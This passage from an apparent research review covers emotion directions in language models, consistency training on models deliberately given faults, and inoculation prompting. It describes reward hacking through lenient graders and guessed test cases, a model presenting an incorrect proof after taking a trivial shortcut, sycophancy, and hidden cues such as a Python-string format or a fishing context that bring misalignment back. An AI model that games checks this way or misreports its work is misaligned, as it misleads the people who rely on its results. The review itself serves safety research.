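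This result is better evidence of an internal change than calm text alone, but the measure reads the activations through the model's vocabulary, and the training had made frustrated wording less likely. A weaker tendency to produce such words, formed in the middle layers, could give the same result. Soligo and colleagues acknowledge that hidden emotions would be hard to detect, because researchers have little besides the text to check a measurement against.

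In *Failing to ragebait the new Gemma*, Dhoot and Shah found that Gemma 4 was far less prone to frustration than Gemma 3 and never deleted itself. Its replies still grew somewhat more frustrated over the conversation, while its written reasoning stayed analytical. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, frustration rose in both. The error bars were wide, and written reasoning is itself an output, so it doesn't directly show the internal state. Gemma 4 also stayed closer than Gemma 3 to its usual position on the Assistant Axis, which is consistent with a steadier assistant character but doesn't show that the position caused the calm.

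### Emotion directions and what they represent

Researchers can also look for emotions in the activations without relying on emotion words. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) describes how Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic found directions for 171 emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Steering along some of them changed the model's behaviour. According to Gautam and colleagues, steering with the "desperation" and "calm" directions moved the rate of reward hacking (exploiting a loophole to pass a task) from about 5 to about 70 per cent.

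Adding the desperation direction increased cheating without any visible desperation in the text. Subtracting the calm direction also increased cheating, but the text then contained capital letters and agitated interruptions. A model's replies can therefore stay calm even when an internal change affects what it does.

van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, looked for similar directions in two small open-weight models. For each emotion, they averaged the activations over nine short stories to get a vector u, then removed what ordinary text has in common:

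v = u − Σ_k (u · p_k) p_k

Here the p_k are the main directions along which 40 neutral stories vary. The main direction of variation among the resulting vectors correlated with human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is, with a peak correlation of 0.83 in Gemma 4 E4B and 0.76 in Apertus 8B, compared with 0.81 for Claude. The researchers did not steer the models, so they confirmed how the vectors are arranged but not whether they influence behaviour.

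Peiris argues that the directions may represent situations instead of emotions. People use the language of desperation to describe being trapped with few options, so a direction built from stories about desperation would also pick up that situation. In one case from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, the model was trying to prove something unprovable. Its desperation reading rose, then fell when it settled on a trivial shortcut, and its satisfaction reading rose as it presented an incorrect proof. Peiris thinks the situational account explains this better, since the model had achieved nothing. But a person who wrongly believed the proof was finished would also be satisfied, so the example gives little reason to prefer either account.

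The difference matters for calmness training because, if the situation drives the behaviour, a model could learn a calm tone and still take the same extreme measures when it runs out of options. The fall in self-deletion after BCT is some evidence against this, but the prompt explicitly gave deletion as an option. A stronger test would be to give the calm-trained Gemma an impossible task with a loophole, then compare its emotion readings and rate of cheating with the original model's.

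Both accounts describe a functional state, defined by what triggers it and what it does, and neither implies that the model feels anything. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) adds that a model can represent fear while attributing it to a fictional character or a user. Peiris similarly reports that Claude's emotion directions follow whichever emotion is relevant at that point in the text, whoever it belongs to, and don't maintain a lasting mood. Evidence that an emotion belongs to the model itself would require a state that tracks the model's own history in a way that human emotion concepts learned from text can't fully explain. Gemma's frustration rises with its own failures, but frustration would also rise in a story about someone who keeps failing.

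## Consistency training on models that already misbehave

BCT could calm Gemma because the model's first reply to a request was already calm, and that reply served as the training target. A model that misbehaves from the start may have no good reply to copy. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) gave models known faults, then tested whether consistency training weakened or strengthened those faults.

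They fine-tuned five open-weight models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, training separate versions of each model to have one of four faults. They used five random seeds for each combination of model and fault, which produced 100 flawed models. They made another eight from two Llama models with 70 billion parameters, using one seed per fault.

The test for reward hacking offered 24 loopholes that a model could exploit for a high score, such as being able to choose a lenient grader. The researchers trained the model on examples of risky financial advice to produce emergent misalignment, in which bad behaviour spreads beyond the narrow subject of the training. They then asked it about other subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of the world.

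The sycophantic models learned from about 20 arithmetic problems in which the user's answer was always right and the model confirmed it. In the test, the user's answer was wrong. The fourth fault, spurious correlation, means relying on an accidental pattern. In the training data, restaurant reviews that mentioned "ambiance" were always positive, and the test reversed this.

Africa and Mani then applied seven kinds of consistency training. Five of these have the flawed model write new training text:

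- Self-Confidence draws three answers to each prompt and keeps the one to which the model gives the highest probability.
- Diverse-Decoding generates three answers with different sampling procedures, and a separate model picks the best.
- Multi-View Consistency asks for the answer in three formats and keeps the plain version only if another format agrees with it.
- Self-Refinement has the model revise a draft.
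- Self-Rewarding has the model score its own answer from 0 to 5 and puts the score in front of it.

The other two are BCT and ACT. Africa and Mani count 602 training runs, but the runs in their statistical tables add up to 682 because the tables include 80 each for BCT and ACT instead of 80 for the two combined.

| Average change in fault rate (percentage points) | Reward hacking | Emergent misalignment | Sycophancy | Spurious correlation |
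|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | −55.2 | −17.2 | +18.8 | +9.5 |
| BCT | −48.5 | −17.5 | +10.0 | −13.2 |
| Average of the other five methods | −9.1 | −1.8 | +4.2 | −0.3 |
| Control: one unselected answer per prompt | −7.1 | −0.8 | −0.7 | +1.2 |

ACT reduced reward hacking in all 20 runs, and BCT did so in 19 of 20. Each method reduced emergent misalignment in 19 of 20 runs. Sycophancy fell in only two of the 20 ACT runs and seven of the 20 BCT runs. The BCT result suggests that sycophancy rose, but chance could also explain it.

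The large reductions may partly reflect damage to the models. On MMLU, where random guessing scores 25 per cent, the models averaged 28.2 per cent after ACT and 25.7 per cent after BCT, compared with about 52 per cent after the other methods. A model that can barely answer questions is probably also bad at finding loopholes. However, a separate breakdown also puts Mistral and GPT-OSS near chance, apparently after the other five methods, so some of the low scores may come from the test setup.

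The training procedure could also have caused damage. Irpan and colleagues took ACT's target activations from a frozen copy of the original model. Africa and Mani, according to their appendix, took the targets for both ACT and BCT from the model being trained, so the targets could change during training. A model that responds the same way to every prompt would then satisfy the loss perfectly, even if it no longer answered any of them.

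### Brittle and coherent faults

Africa and Mani propose that consistency training strengthens whatever stays the same when the prompt or the sampling changes. Reward-hacking replies have little in common. One repeats the same question to raise a count, while another guesses the test cases. Training for agreement should therefore average them away. The sycophantic replies mostly follow one template of validation and praise, which the same training should reinforce.

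As evidence, they compared the training text that the 8B and 70B instruction-tuned Llama models produced for the same prompts. The KL divergence between the two models was about ten times as large for reward hacking as for sycophancy. This result fits the proposal, but the comparison measures how much two models differ, not how much one model changes when somebody rewords the prompt.

The restaurant reviews are harder to explain. "Ambiance means a good review" is a very coherent fault, yet the five text-generating methods hardly changed it on average, and BCT reduced it. Model size also matters. None of the ten runs on 70B models reduced reward hacking, and the average rate rose by 23.0 points. Africa and Mani suggest that larger models exploit loopholes more coherently. That may be true, but unless researchers measure a fault's coherence before training, the proposal can fit either outcome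 after the fact.

### When picking the best answer makes a fault worse

Some consistency methods generate several answers and train on the one with the highest score. Africa and Mani proved when this should strengthen a fault. Let η(s) be the probability that an answer with score s shows the fault. If a method draws k answers independently and keeps the one with the highest score, then

P(kept answer shows the fault) = E[η(max(S_1, …, S_k))]

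where S_1 to S_k are the scores and E is the average over possible draws. Drawing more answers raises the highest score. If η rises with the score, the kept answer is therefore at least as likely to show the fault as a single random answer, and drawing more answers can only increase the risk. If η falls with the score, selection reduces the fault instead.

Suppose half of a model's answers get a high score and half a low one, and a fault appears in 60 per cent of the high-scoring answers and 20 per cent of the low-scoring ones. A random answer then has the fault 40 per cent of the time. If we draw three answers and keep the one with the highest score, the chance that at least one has a high score is 7/8, so the kept answer has the fault with probability 7/8 × 0.6 + 1/8 × 0.2 = 0.55. If the fault were equally common in both groups, selection would not change how often it appears.

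The researchers' findings are closer to the second situation. In most cases, the fault rate differed by less than ten points between low- and high-scoring answers. The effect also didn't grow steadily with the number of candidates. On Llama 8B, Self-Rewarding reduced reward hacking by 22.0 points with one candidate and not at all with eight.

Africa and Mani conclude that the main cause is a shift in the training text. The text that a method produces differs from what the flawed model would usually write, and training on it changes the model regardless of which answers the method keeps. They also found that replacing half of this text with answers from an ordinary Llama 8B model strengthened the reduction in reward hacking, while answers from a 70B model nearly eliminated it. The sizes of these effects are unreliable, because the paper reports an impossible drop of 39 points from a starting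 rate of 23 per cent.

The control in the table tests this conclusion more directly. For each prompt, the flawed model wrote the answer it found most probable, then trained on it with no scoring or filtering. This reduced reward hacking and emergent misalignment by nearly as much as the five methods did on average, so much of the methods' benefit seems to come from further training on the model's own answers. One exception is Diverse-Decoding, which reduced reward hacking by 27.7 points.

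The control did not increase average sycophancy, so Africa and Mani infer that selection contributes to the increase seen with other methods. The evidence for this is weaker. The fault rate hardly varied with the score for sycophancy either, and Diverse-Decoding, which picks the best of three answers, slightly reduced average sycophancy. Self-Refinement, which rewrites a single draft, caused the largest increase of the five methods, at 7.8 points.

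### Why sycophancy grew here and shrank elsewhere

Most of the increase in sycophancy from the five text-generating methods came from the base version of Llama 8B, where it rose by an average of 19.8 points. In the instruction-tuned version, it fell by 0.2 points. If the five smaller models count about equally towards the overall average of 4.2, sycophancy rose by only about 0.3 points on average in the other four, though that average could hide rises and falls in individual models. Africa and Mani credit assistant training with protecting the instruction-tuned version. They don't give this comparison for ACT or BCT, so the result doesn't show that an instruction-tuned model would be safe from those methods.

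The main statistical test may make sycophancy look more responsive to consistency training than it is. The test counts how often a fault became less frequent, so a run with no change counts against improvement. The flawed models were sycophantic 77.6 per cent of the time before consistency training, so some may have had little room to get worse.

Even so, ACT clearly increased sycophancy, whereas Irpan and colleagues had used it to reduce sycophancy. Africa and Mani attribute the difference to the models' starting points. Irpan and colleagues used ordinary models that usually answered honestly when the prompt contained no misleading cue, so consistency training spread the honest behaviour to prompts that did contain one. A model that is already sycophantic may answer sycophantically even without the cue, and training then spreads the sycophancy.

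This explanation is sensible, but it doesn't quite fit their own example. The clean prompt asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21 and contains no opinion for the model to agree with. The wrapped prompt adds the user's wrong answer. After ten passes through about 20 confirmations, a model might still have learned to praise the user regardless. Reading its replies to the clean prompts would show whether it does.

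The starting point may also help explain the fall in emergent misalignment. The flawed models had learned to give risky advice from prompts in which the user said they were willing to take significant risks. BCT's training targets were the models' responses to prompts without that statement. If the models were less reckless on those prompts, BCT trained them to copy better behaviour.

### Explaining a fault away during training

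Inoculation prompting is meant to stop a fault from spreading while a model trains on flawed data. The prompt requests or explains the fault and is present only during training, as noted in the comparison with preventative steering. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) described the method in *Inoculation Prompting*, and Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) published a paper with the same main title the same month.

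In one experiment, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, with the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish". The trained model answered other questions in English but still often used capitals. Training with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" similarly prevented most of the emergent misalignment from three narrow datasets, and the model still learned the narrow behaviour in each.

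Tan and colleagues think the prompt works by making the fault less surprising. If a model gives a Spanish word a probability of 0.01, the cross-entropy loss is about 4.6, and training strongly pushes the model towards Spanish everywhere. If the prompt raises the probability to 0.9, the loss is about 0.11, so training changes the model much less.

Two experiments support this. In one, a placebo prompt that mentioned writing code, but not the flaws in it, failed to prevent misalignment from insecure code. In the other, the researchers taught a Qwen model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish. The prompt "You are Bob" then inoculated the model against Spanish about as well as a direct instruction did, although a similar association between Alice and capital letters had a weaker effect.

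Wichers and colleagues found that prompts which produced the fault more strongly before training also protected better against it, so developers can compare candidate prompts without training a model on each one. But the prompt may remain strongly linked to the fault after training. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) cites a small experiment by Bejjani in which the prompts that protected best also brought the fault back most strongly.

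### When the fault comes back

Dubiński and colleagues found that an inoculated model can still misbehave under a harmless system prompt, even one that shares only a few words with the training prompt or asks for the opposite. In one experiment, models trained without inoculation showed a harmful persona in 31 per cent of replies. Inoculated models almost never showed it without a system prompt, but did so in nearly every reply when the researchers restored the training prompt. This result may not be typical, because a much narrower set of cues triggered the behaviour when the inoculation prompt was worded differently.

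Training a model on its own answers reduces the problem. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, then restored the training prompt and asked about other subjects. The model gave misaligned replies 11.6 per cent of the time if the wrong answers were its own and 21.6 per cent if they came from Qwen. Including written reasoning in the examples also helped. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate was 3.1 per cent with the reasoning and 6.3 per cent when the researchers removed it from the same examples.

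These conditions matter because, as Dubiński and colleagues note, Anthropic has begun to use inoculation prompting in training Claude. Anthropic's researchers reported that it cut emergent misalignment by 75 to 90 per cent in reinforcement learning, where the model learns from its own answers and reasoning. They tested the model without the training prompt, so their results can't show how much misalignment would appear with that prompt present.

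The effect also depends on the model and the method. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) repeated the trivia experiment on Qwen3-32B and found three misaligned replies out of 721 under a harmless cue, a low rate like that in the original experiment. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that misalignment spread less to related prompts when the inoculated training data also included examples of the model reporting on itself.

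### Copying the good behaviour back

BCT suits an inoculated model because the model already has good behaviour to copy. Gautam and colleagues used it to cut the rate of misaligned answers to nearly zero when the training prompt was restored. It worked about as well without first removing target replies that a judge model rated poorly.

The repair also worked on prompts the model had not trained on. Gautam and colleagues tried 17 of them, including paraphrases of the training prompt and descriptions of a character who might have the fault. For models trained on bad advice about extreme sports, none of the paraphrases or character descriptions produced misaligned answers more than 3 per cent of the time. For bad medical and financial advice, the rate was at most 4 per cent on every prompt except the strongest, which openly asked for a malicious assistant. Misaligned answers to that prompt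 are less worrying than misaligned answers to a harmless one, because the user has asked for them.

A neutral training prompt that only named the topic, such as sports advice, left about as large a gap between behaviour with and without the prompt as one that described the fault. This seems to count against the idea that a prompt becomes a cue because it describes the fault, although Gautam and colleagues take the result as confirmation of it. Developers should therefore be wary of any fixed wording that accompanies bad examples, even if it sounds harmless.

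### What to test before and after training

Before using BCT or ACT, developers can sample the model's replies to the clean prompts and measure any faults in them, because training will copy those faults. Africa and Mani recommend first repairing coherent faults, such as sycophancy, through supervised training or by training the model towards answers that people prefer. Reading many replies to reworded prompts would help identify these faults. If the same bad behaviour keeps appearing, consistency training is unlikely to remove it. Training on single unselected answers is a useful baseline for testing whether a more elaborate method adds anything.

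Developers need to test for more than the target behaviour after training, as the side effects of calmness training also showed. In Africa and Mani's experiments, the average score on StrongREJECT, which tests whether models help with harmful requests, rose from 0.003 before consistency training to 0.113 afterwards, and 489 of 494 runs got worse. One passage in their appendix calls this rise a safety improvement, but the main text and the figure's caption say that higher scores mean more harmful help. Reward hacking fell in the smaller models but rose in the 70B ones, so developers also need to test the model they intend to release rather than a smaller one.

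The tests should include contexts that resemble the training data. A developer who used an inoculation prompt can test the model with the original prompt, a paraphrase and a version with the opposite meaning. The format of a request can also matter. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tested a related method in reinforcement learning and found that its protection weakened when the test questions included extra instructions. Ordinary inoculation prompting was much less affected.

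Cues can also form without an inoculation prompt. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 90 per cent insecure code and 10 per cent ordinary chats. The model gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4 per cent of the time, but the rate rose to 25 per cent when the system prompt told it to format its answer as a Python string. Another model, first trained only on insecure code, gave almost no misaligned answers after further training on 10,000 ordinary chats, but the cue still raised the rate about tenfold, to 0.41 per cent.

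Developers can look for such cues only if they know what was wrong with the data. In another experiment, a fifth of the training recipes, all for fish, contained poisonous ingredients. The model gave misaligned answers 8.7 per cent of the time when a user was bored on a fishing trip, but never when the user was bored on a road trip. A developer who didn't know about the recipes would have had little reason to ask about fishing.
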